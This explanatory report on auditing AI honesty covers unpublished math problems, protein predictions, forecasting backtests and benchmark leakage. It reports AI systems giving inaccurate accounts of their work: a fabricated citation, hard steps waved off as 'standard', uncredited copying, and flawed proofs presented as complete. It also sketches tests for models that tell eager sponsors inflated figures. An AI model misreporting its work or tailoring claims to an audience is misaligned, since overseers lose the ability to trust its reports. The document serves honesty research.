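Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil has only nine results because errors on OpenAI's side stopped its run on problem 6. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed that problem, which is probably why *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as six or seven.

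The problems differ in how well they would serve an honesty audit. Four are theorems to prove, so the model is told what is true and has to supply only the argument. Four others are yes-or-no questions. In problem 7, the question is whether a certain space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove a result that suggested the answer was "yes", then found a counterexample. All four systems correctly answered "no".

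This would make a good honesty question. An auditor could ask the same model again while posing as a researcher whose next paper depends on the space being contractible. If the model then answers "yes", it is asserting something it can disprove.

Problem 3, by contrast, is useful because nobody has the full answer. In it, a set of weights adds up to one, and each weight is counted with probability *p*. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which the counted weights total at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The contributors had a proof that this holds for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for every value up to 1/3 may be as hard as settling a conjecture almost forty years old.

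ProofCouncil passed with a partial answer that covered some individual values and ruled out others. UCLA Moonshot and ChatGPT offered arguments for the whole range up to 1/3, but both failed. An overseer choosing among the three solutions might well prefer one that seems complete. The contributors knew that a complete answer would be a remarkable discovery, so they had reason to be suspicious.

### Error or dishonesty in the referee reports

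Although the referees were judging the mathematics rather than the models' honesty, their reports often record what a model claimed to have proved or read, as well as what was wrong with it. An auditor can therefore search the reports for claims that the model had reason to doubt.

ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 shows the habit of calling a hard step "standard". Before seeing any AI solution, the problem's contributors wrote that the difficult part would be verifying that their construction works, and gave AI systems a 40–50% chance of managing it. ChatGPT spent a long time on easy material, then covered this step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. The contributors had already identified the step as hard, so hindsight can't explain their judgment that it needed a real proof.

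ChatGPT may have believed that the step was standard. Mathematicians often use the phrase, and a model trained on many papers may produce it wherever a paper would. Asking ChatGPT for the standard argument in a separate conversation would help show whether it believed this, since it would either admit that there is none or confidently write a bad one.

False citations are more serious, because they imply that someone else has already checked the claim. On problem 4, ChatGPT presented a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such statement.

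That citation is false, and it is also a lie if the model knew it had no source for it. An auditor could check the systems' logs, which the organisers published, for signs that ChatGPT had opened the paper. If it had read Proposition 9.1 and then misreported it, faulty memory would be a poor excuse. If it had never opened the paper, it may have sincerely expected the theorem to be there, but it still presented a guess as a quotation.

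Two of the failed solutions to problem 3 suggest error. ChatGPT and UCLA Moonshot, which uses the same model, both relied on a comparison theorem that they wrongly attributed to published work. The referees constructed a counterexample to Moonshot's version. When separate runs produce the same imaginary theorem, the model may well have a stable false belief about the literature. A single run would be much weaker evidence of such a belief.

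Uncredited borrowing is harder to classify. Richard Schwartz, who set problem 2, had published a proof of a closely related result. ProofCouncil adapted parts of his paper line by line without citing it, and reused his term "T-patterns" and his labels B, T, D and H. The organisers say they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

Leaving out a source isn't in itself a lie, because the model has asserted nothing false. The copied labels show that Schwartz's paper influenced the solution, but not that the model could have named the paper. An auditor could test this by asking who introduced "T-patterns" in this setting. If the model names Schwartz, it can identify the source it left out, and it would be lying if it also claimed the argument as its own. Even without such a claim, the omission deprives an overseer of the easiest way to check the work.

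Of the twenty-two solutions that didn't pass, the editors describe four as openly partial or incomplete. A fifth said at the start that it was partial but mostly read as though it were complete. None of ChatGPT's five failures is among them.

The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT may explain part of this. It included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which left the model no acceptable way to report failure. Two of the four clear admissions came from ProofCouncil and UCLA Moonshot, which are built mainly on the same model, so systems built on it can evidently produce solutions that acknowledge a gap. But these harnesses also run separate checks, and one of those may have found the gap. An auditor could test the effect of the instruction by running ChatGPT again without it.

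The other two clear admissions came from Princeton Momus. Its developers reported that a fault had corrupted some runs and that the surrounding software had inserted "Disclaimer" statements into the output, so some of the apparent candour may have come from the software rather than Gemini.

The sharpest contrast is on problem 5, which is about whether a randomly changing system can have more than one *invariant measure*, a distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. UCLA Moonshot listed conditions that would rule out a second one and acknowledged that it hadn't shown any of them to hold. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, but it cited a result as if it applied to every starting state, when the result applies only to almost every one. The difference matters because a second invariant measure could be concentrated on the exceptions. ChatGPT had described the claim about every state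 as the key point.

The referees rejected both solutions, and the editors said that ChatGPT's error would be hard for a non-expert to find. A rejection is the same whether a solution admits a gap or hides it, although the two would affect an overseer very differently.

### Negative marks in the third batch

In October 2026 the organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty reviewers graded five systems' solutions to ten new problems, whose human solutions were at most twelve pages long. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

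*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the correctness scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Declining scores zero, and an average of at least 0.5 counts as correct.

| System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
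| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (declined 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof confirms the scores of 9, 7 and 0, while the scores for MerLean and Siege come from Jiang and colleagues. The organisers state that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. This fits the individual scores, since GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.67 on the one problem that ProofCouncil did not solve.

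In a comparison with June, the organisers credit ProofCouncil with two more correct answers than before, which implies seven in the second batch, but the referees had passed only six. The organisers seem to have counted the problem that ProofCouncil lost to the technical failure.

The new scale rewards a system for knowing when it has failed. Suppose a system can solve three of the ten problems and knows which three. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, it scores −4 for submitting all ten solutions and 3 for submitting only the correct ones. Under the June rules, it would have passed three problems either way. On any scale where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should expect to score higher by declining when its confidence is below 50%.

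Siege submitted five solutions, of which three were correct. To check whether it was right to decline the other five problems, an auditor could have referees grade any unsubmitted drafts in the logs, without telling them that Siege had withheld the drafts. Declining was right if all of them were wrong, but too cautious if several were correct.

Like the June verdicts, the scale has no separate mark for admitting gaps. The attribution score covers a small part of this. GPT-6 Astra gave adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions, while ProofCouncil did so in seven. For an honesty audit, referees could also record whether the system's description of each solution as complete or partial matches their verdict.

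Anyone choosing a reference model also has to judge the model separately from its harness. In a harness, the model may write a false proof in one call and reject it in another, so the whole system declines honestly. But the KL penalty applies only to the model, so it preserves the model's tendency to write false proofs. The auditor should therefore question the model directly, as the organisers did with GPT-6 Astra, or grade its drafts before the harness removes them.

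### Protein structures and unpublished experiments

Biologists have used held-back answers since 1994 in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's three-dimensional structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence but keep the structure private. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones. If the laboratory hasn't finished when the predictions are due, the structure is a delayed answer rather than an unreleased one.

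Prediction programs also estimate their error at each position in the protein. CASP is therefore a good source of questions about calibration, since the real structure shows where a program underestimated its error. It is poorly suited to studying lies, because a program that only predicts structures makes no claims to a user that could be compared with its estimates.

An auditor can use the prediction program's result to test honesty only if a language model reports it. Suppose the program gives low confidence to the part of the protein where a drug should bind. The auditor passes this output to the model and asks for a summary, once for a structural biologist and once for a manager who is eager to start making the drug. If the model warns the biologist but assures the manager that the region is reliable, it has probably lied to the manager.

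The true structure is unreleased, which helps because a model that remembered the real shape might sincerely disregard the program's low confidence. The auditor can also use the held-back structure to check whether the program's doubts were justified.

A laboratory could do something similar with a finished experiment by publishing a salted hash of the results, describing the experiment to the model and asking what the experiment found. As with a delayed answer, this tests only whether the model honestly states what it expects, and a wrong confidence figure on its own would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

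The better design is to give the model the unpublished data. Suppose a trial found that a treatment had no measurable effect. The model can work this out from the data, while an overseer who reads only the model's summary can't. The auditor asks for a neutral analysis, then for a report to a sponsor who hopes the treatment works. If the model finds no effect in the analysis but claims one in the report, it has probably lied about a result it had just calculated.

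The question should be about what the experiment found, not whether the treatment works. A single experiment can give a misleading result, so the laboratory's data are ground truth only for what it found.

### Fewer hard problems, more to read

AI models are getting better at proving unpublished lemmas. Between June and October 2026, the number that OpenAI's publicly available model solved without a harness rose from five to seven out of ten. Models have also begun to settle open mathematical questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski, 2026) lists OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, a July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge attributed to Claude Fable 5, and ten further results from OpenAI in August.

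Fewer unpublished results are therefore hard enough to measure ability. This partly helps honesty audits, as the saturation of question sets does. But auditors can use each unreleased answer only until it becomes public.

The shortage of referees is harder to overcome. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the second batch was that the solutions were hard to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The second batch used thirty referees for thirty-nine solutions. At that ratio, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take about 555 experts.

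Using models as referees saves time but makes the review less independent. In Jiang and colleagues' harness, AI workers reviewed their own results and rejected 3 of 831. A separate model call reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The sample wasn't random, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole collection, but they suggest that models judge their own work leniently. The second reviewer was also a model, so its review was not fully independent either.

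Formal proofs reduce the reading much further. A program checks proofs written in Lean, a language for stating and checking mathematics, so no expert has to referee them. Adamczewski uses this to test models on 68 open conjectures, asking them to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Nobody needs to know the answers beforehand.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the accompanying English claims. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The theory is a simplified relative of the one physicists use for the forces inside atomic nuclei. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official problem excludes the kind of existence OpenAI proved. The proof obtains the theory as the limit of a series of approximations, but according to the post,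 it doesn't show that the limit has the properties the problem requires.

The critic is openly hostile to OpenAI, and the dispute is about the company's description, which may not have come from the model. But the objection could be right even if every line of the Lean proof is valid. The full explanation is 1,147 pages long, and few overseers could tell from such a document whether a one-sentence summary was fair. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, describes the outside group's assessments of the material beyond pure Yang–Mills theory as highly incomplete.

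Auditors can use this gap to test honesty. They can give a model a formal theorem that an expert has privately described in plain language, and ask it to explain the result first to a specialist and then to a press officer who wants a breakthrough. The checking program verifies the proof, and the expert's unreleased description is the ground truth for what the theorem means. If the model tells the specialist about a crucial limitation but tells the press officer there is none, ignorance can't easily explain the difference.

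## Forecasting questions that resolve later

The answer to a forecasting question doesn't exist until the question resolves, so holding it back doesn't depend on people keeping quiet, as it does with an unreleased answer. When a model estimates the chance that a drug trial will succeed by March, its developer, its overseer and the auditor don't yet know the outcome. The developer can't have trained the model on the answer, and the auditor can't leak it or secretly change it.

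Since the model can't know the outcome either, an honesty test can examine only whether it faithfully reports what it expects.

### Running a live test

In a *live test*, the auditor asks about events that are still open, in five steps:

1. Write the question and a rule for settling it. "Will the trial succeed?" is too vague. "Will the company announce by 31 March that the trial met its primary goal?" names an event, a deadline and a source. The rule should also cover awkward cases, such as a postponed trial.
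2. Record the forecast, along with the date, the full prompt, the model version and everything the model could read. Publishing a salted hash of this record lets outsiders check that nobody has edited it.
3. Wait for the deadline without rewording the question.
4. Resolve the question. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should apply the rule.
5. Score the forecast, usually by the Brier score.

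ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, does this continuously. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Programs generate the other half from databases, such as whether a country will see more battles in the next month than its recent average. According to Epoch AI, the system checks for new outcomes every night and converts forecasters' results to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

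### Backtests and how they leak

Live tests can take months, so researchers often use *backtests* instead. They ask the model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date, using only information from before that date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain how later information gets in anyway.

Sometimes the choice of question gives the answer away. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher might use the question in a 2025 backtest. But the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so nobody in 2025 could have confirmed a "yes". A model that knows the date of the backtest can deduce "no" without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues call this *logical leakage*.

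Researchers have found that some questions in published forecasting datasets can be answered just by knowing when they resolved. A 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset have this flaw. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions are trivial for anyone who knows that they had resolved by August 2024.

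Questions that a language model writes from old news articles are worse, because news mostly reports things that happened. One question in Dai, Teehan and Ren's dataset is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question's existence strongly suggests that it happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate, subjectively, that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way. They also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer from the wording of the questions alone. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, and up to 80% of those with four options, where guessing gets 25%. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got 55% and 59%, not much better than guessing.

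A researcher can prevent the Queen Elizabeth problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This doesn't solve the problem with news articles, because solving that requires questions that people wrote before the event.

### Searching the past with today's search engine

Forecasting systems usually search the web, and backtests often rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. The filter can fail when a site has updated an old page or when a page carries the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January–September of that year. They got a page dated January that mentioned the prize.

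A search engine can leak later information even when every page it returns is correctly dated, because it ranks those pages using more recent data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the results leaned towards American politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common these failures are in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, set each date filter to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

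| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

A system that read only ten pages per question would presumably encounter fewer leaks. The model's ratings are also imperfect, since they exactly matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

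Some of the leaks would be hard to filter out. A 2016 article about North Korea's missiles contained nothing from after the cutoff, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflict up to 2025 that included no war, which reveals that the answer is no.

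El Lahib and colleagues tested how much the leaks help by having a model forecast 93 questions. With clean pages, its Brier loss was 0.242, about what it would get by saying 50% every time. With pages containing major leaks, the loss fell to 0.108. A reader who saw only the second figure would mistake a model with almost no forecasting ability for a good forecaster. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because the researchers chose these for having a page that revealed the answer.

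El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead. This keeps out later text, but if researchers use today's search engine to rank the saved pages, the ranking can still reflect events that happened after the copy was made.

### Knowledge after the cutoff

A model without search should have no information about events after its training data end. Developers publish an end date, the *training cutoff*, as guidance for users, but they may add later material in the final stages of training.

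Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. If the model knew the date all along, its first reply was a false denial. But in October, newspapers had discussed a possible November visit, so Paleka and colleagues accept that the model may have guessed.

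Questions that resolved after the model's release are safer, provided the developer hasn't since added news to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. Claude's system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

Leaks also make it harder to judge whether a model is being honest. Suppose a model remembers that an event happened, and the prompt tells it to forecast as if from the year before. If it replies "60%", its answer differs from what it believes without being a lie, because the auditor asked it to set its knowledge aside. A live test avoids this problem because the model can say what it expects.

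### Measuring the leak

The usual check for leaked answers is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can wrongly flag a model that has seen none of the answers. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Even without a leak, a model's training data are more useful for predicting the months just after they end than the following year, so its scores drop over time as they would with a leak.

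Asking more questions doesn't help an auditor work out how much a model gained from leaks. Suppose the model's average Brier loss on events before its cutoff is 0.10. Without leaks, the loss might have been 0.10, 0.15 or, in principle, anything up to 1, and the scores are consistent with all of these. The auditor needs outside information about how the model would have done without leaks.

Auditors can check for leaked answers by comparing a model's error before and after its training cutoff, if they know that date accurately. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff suggests that the model had memorised earlier outcomes. Auditors can also estimate the effect of leaks with a control model that hasn't seen the answers and whose knowledge goes stale at the same rate. Suppose the audited model's loss is 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.18 after it, while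 the control's loss on the same questions goes from 0.15 to 0.19. Staleness accounts for 0.04 of the audited model's 0.06 rise, so leaks lowered its earlier loss by about 0.02, and its adjusted loss before the cutoff is about 0.14.

A faint memory can distort a score a lot. If a leak moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome, the remaining error is 1 − w times what it was, and the Brier loss squares this:

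**reduction in loss = honest loss × (1 − (1 − w)²)**

Suppose an event happened and the honest forecast for it was 40%, which gives a squared-error loss of 0.36. A leak that closes half the gap to 100% raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the loss by three quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on nearly the same 95 million word-pieces of text. Both copies saw news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. The extra benefit was indistinguishable from zero for questions whose outcomes they hadn't planted, and rose to 0.063 for outcomes planted 64 times. The leak also showed up as a jump at the cutoff, but the jump was about twice the average benefit per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" in general and hurt its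 later forecasts.

On forecasting questions, GPT-5.5 was the only commercial model with a significant jump at its own cutoff (0.078, in December 2025). With different controls, the jump was smaller and not significant. Five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious showed no significant leakage after adjustment, but the test could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. The method also flagged GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on dated programming problems, where there is other evidence of contamination. Their success rates fell by 9 and 9.5 percentage points at their own cutoffs, relative to other models. The results also depend on the choice of control. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was too weak to show the same staleness, they found an apparent leak of 0.055 in a model that had none by the better comparison.

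These corrections apply to averages, so they can correct leaderboard scores, but they don't show which of a model's answers came from memory. An auditor who wants to compare individual forecasts needs questions that haven't resolved yet.

### What a forecast can show about honesty

A single wrong forecast doesn't show that a model was dishonest. If a model gives an event an 80% chance and the event doesn't happen, the model may still have been honest and well calibrated, since one in five such events should not happen. To test honesty, the auditor has to compare the probabilities the model gives different people for the same event.

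Suppose the auditor asks about 100 engineering projects, each with a milestone due within three months. The model discusses each project in two conversations containing the same documents, one with the project's sponsor, who is hoping for good news, and one with an analyst who has no stake in it. On average, the model tells sponsors there is an 80% chance of meeting the milestone and tells analysts 55%.

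As with factual questions, the auditor first has to measure how much the model's estimates vary when the audience stays the same, and keep new evidence out of the sponsor's message. If the sponsor's message includes the fact that the team is working weekends, the analyst's version should include it too, because it is a reason for the model to raise its estimate.

If the gap remains, either the model has given at least one audience a figure it doesn't believe, or it has no stable belief to report. The auditor can establish this on the first day, before any outcomes are known, but can't yet tell which figure is wrong.

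The outcome of a single project hardly helps. If the project meets its milestone, this favours the 80% figure over the 55% figure by 80 to 55, or about 1.5 to 1. If it misses, this favours 55% by 45 to 20, or about 2.3 to 1. A hundred projects are far more informative, provided their outcomes are independent:

| Milestones met | Brier loss, sponsors (80%) | Brier loss, analysts (55%) | Likely reading |
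|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.310 | 0.248 | The model could give an accurate figure and gave sponsors an inflated one |
| 67 | 0.238 | 0.236 | Both figures were off, in opposite directions |
| 80 | 0.160 | 0.223 | Sponsors got the accurate figure, and the model was too gloomy with analysts |

If 80% were the right probability, 55 successes would be more than six standard deviations below the expected number, so chance does not plausibly explain the first row. Resolving the questions therefore also shows the direction and size of the error. It tests the best innocent explanation for the model's answers, that something about the sponsor's version led it to a better estimate.

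Even the first row doesn't prove what the model believed. It might have sincerely believed the 80% it gave sponsors and given analysts an accurate forecast by luck, although luck is a poor explanation when the pattern holds across many kinds of project. A model that exaggerates to everyone also shows no gap between the two audiences.

### Scores that reward something other than honesty

Developers who choose a reference model by its forecasting score can reward dishonest forecasts, even with a proper scoring rule, because the forecasts most likely to come first can differ from those that give the best average score.

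Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Someone secretly flips a fair coin to decide whether a whole series of later coins will land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. An honest forecaster, not knowing which, says 50% for every flip. A gambler says two thirds every time. Under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so closer to zero is better), they can expect these averages:

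| | Series favours heads | Series favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster, 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Gambler on heads, 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Gambler on tails, 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but will almost never win a long contest, because someone who gambled will have guessed right. Real questions can also depend on a single uncertain event. Many forecasts made in September 2024 about American policy depended on who would win the presidential election, and a forecaster could do very well by treating a close race as settled, if they picked the winner. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to shaping his answers to raise his chance of coming first.

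Paleka and colleagues don't claim that current models do this deliberately. But a developer who tests fifty versions over one period and keeps the best may select an overconfident one by accident. A lucky bet is less likely to win if the developer tests over several separate periods, with different forecasting dates. The sponsor test has the same problem. If one recession could sink all hundred projects, the test is much closer to having one independent question than a hundred.

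The Brier score penalizes small misstatements very lightly, so a model loses little by understating the chance of a rare event. If a model believes that a plant has a 5% chance of a serious accident this year but tells the owner 0%, its expected loss rises by only 0.0025. To find out whether a model plays down unlikely disasters, an auditor has to compare what it tells different audiences about them.

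Errors in resolution also create an incentive to misreport, though a smaller one. Paleka and colleagues cite repeated mistakes by the prediction market Polymarket, and an automated system that resolved 1–5% of questions wrongly. If 5% of outcomes get the wrong label, events with a 99% chance of happening will be recorded as having happened only about 94% of the time. A model that believes 99% would score better by saying 94%.

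### How good the forecasts are now

Models now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on the questions these contests use. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

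The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for the difficulty of later questions they never saw. Good Judgment objects to this in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasting, so it has an obvious interest, but the institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and has announced a new round of human forecasts.

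Metaculus has more recent evidence from professionals and AI systems forecasting the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

This makes honesty more important, since an overseer who can't forecast better than the model has little basis for questioning its figures. But the top entries are often harnesses that combine several models with search, such as Cassi's. A developer can't use a harness as a reference model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

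### Copied forecasts

Some of this skill may come from copying human forecasts. People on Manifold had been betting since 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so a model could match the crowd by finding its estimate. ForecastBench even gives entrants on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before the forecast is due.

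Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post by a pseudonymous author, calculates how well a forecaster would score by simply copying the market price. On market questions in August 2026, this forecaster would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 when they weren't given the price, barely above an uninformed guess, and 68.1 when they were.

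The post's headline claim is that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price they were shown. This overstates the result, because the test uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one shown and somewhat more accurate. Dominus also acknowledges that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying.

Copying the market price can be honest, since a sensible forecaster may sincerely adopt a good estimate. But it weakens the honesty test. A model that repeats the price will give the sponsor and the analyst the same number, and an overseer who can see the price can catch a model that departs from it. An auditor should prefer questions that no market covers, or at least keep the price out of the prompt and block searches for it.

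### Subjects and horizons

Questions without a prediction market are also closer to the questions on which overseers would have to trust a model's answer. Forecasting sites cover what their users enjoy predicting. Polymarket leans towards sport and cryptocurrency prices, and Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym today. Paleka and colleagues tabulated 6,402 ForecastBench questions by source. Half came from a single database of armed conflict and followed a couple of templates.

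The questions also tend to resolve soon. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May 2026. Many ForecastBench market questions are nearly settled when models see them, with half of the prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A model may report such forecasts honestly and still distort its estimate of what a new technology will do in ten years, which nobody will be able to correct for a long time.

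Overseers often need *conditional* forecasts, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Conditional forecasts are also harder to audit, because if the city reads the forecast and keeps its budget, the question never resolves. If the model exaggerated the danger, its forecast would have helped prevent the cut that could have exposed the exaggeration. The auditor can still compare what the model tells a supporter of the cut with what it tells an opponent, but can't use an outcome to determine which of them it misled.

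## How answers leak and what a leak does to the result

Unlike a live forecast, an exam question or an unpublished lemma has an answer from the day its author writes it down, and that answer can reach a model at any time afterwards. These questions also have no resolution date, so the auditor can't check for leaks by looking for a jump in error at the training cutoff, as researchers do with backtests.

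### How a model gets the answer

Answers leak most directly through training data. Someone posts a question and its answer online, a developer collects the page along with millions of others, and the model trains on it. The page may be a forum thread about a single problem, so the developer may not notice that the problem came from a test.

Even without a leak, a model can sometimes find the answer in the literature, and keeping the question secret can't prevent this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

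A model with web access can look for such papers during the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* defends this because the problems aren't public and the rules allow looking up papers. That is reasonable for a test of ability. In an honesty audit, it also matters whether an overseer could have found and understood the same paper, since that overseer wouldn't have needed to rely on the model. Searching can also leak the questions, because a model that types part of a private question into a search engine discloses that part to whoever runs the engine.

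To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the auditor has to send the company the questions. OpenAI kept the prompts from the First Proof trials for thirty days. Keeping prompts does no harm unless someone later trains a model on them, and people disagree about how likely that is. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post, one person tentatively put the odds against OpenAI doing so at 2 to 1 or more.

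A developer may also have the questions because it paid for them. Even if it never trains on them, it can test many versions of a model on them and keep the version that scores highest. Or it can write thousands of similar questions and train on those, which leaks no answers but teaches the model what the audit looks like.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through |
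|---|---|---|
| Private split (some questions stay unpublished) | Training on public copies | Provider logs, developer access, answers in the literature |
| Canary string | Accidental training, if developers filter for it | Copies that leave the string out |
| No-retention agreement | Test prompts turning up in later training data | A breach that the auditor can't see |
| Offline testing | Looking up answers during the test | Anything the model learned in training |
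| Rewritten questions | Recall of the exact wording | Recall of the underlying result |
| Retirement after use | Leaks from one test to the next | Leaks before or during the first test |

A *canary string* is a long random sequence of characters that the makers of a test put in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for it and discard any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on at least one such file. Failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the model hasn't trained on the questions, because someone may have copied them without the string.

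Rewriting a question works best when it changes the answer. If the original question asks for a count in dimension 7, the auditor can ask about dimension 9 and see whether the model gives the old number. But someone then has to work out the new answer, which may take an expert hours for a research-level question. Changing only the wording takes less work, but a model that remembers the result can still repeat it.

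Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* explains that models attempt the benchmark's 68 open conjectures without internet access, using a stored collection of mathematics papers. Epoch AI expects solutions to reach training data eventually. It can then drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This works because the date of each solution is public, whereas nobody knows when the answer to an ordinary expert-only question first became available.

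Auditors can also keep writing new questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that exposure to old software vulnerabilities may have affected the results of existing security tests, so the company built a new test using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. This is a sensible precaution, but the test is internal, so outsiders have to take the company's word for how it chose the questions.

None of these defences stops a developer from training on questions of the same style.

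### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Questions can stay off the internet and still reach a developer, as happened with FrontierMath. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were not to email about the problems or use shared online editors. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, and many people assumed that no AI company could see it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed it scored 25% on the benchmark. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

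The complaint in the post was that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that not telling them had been a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the launch of o3. He also said OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a fuller account. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see all the solutions except those to a *holdout set* of 50 problems, which Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI also conceded that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

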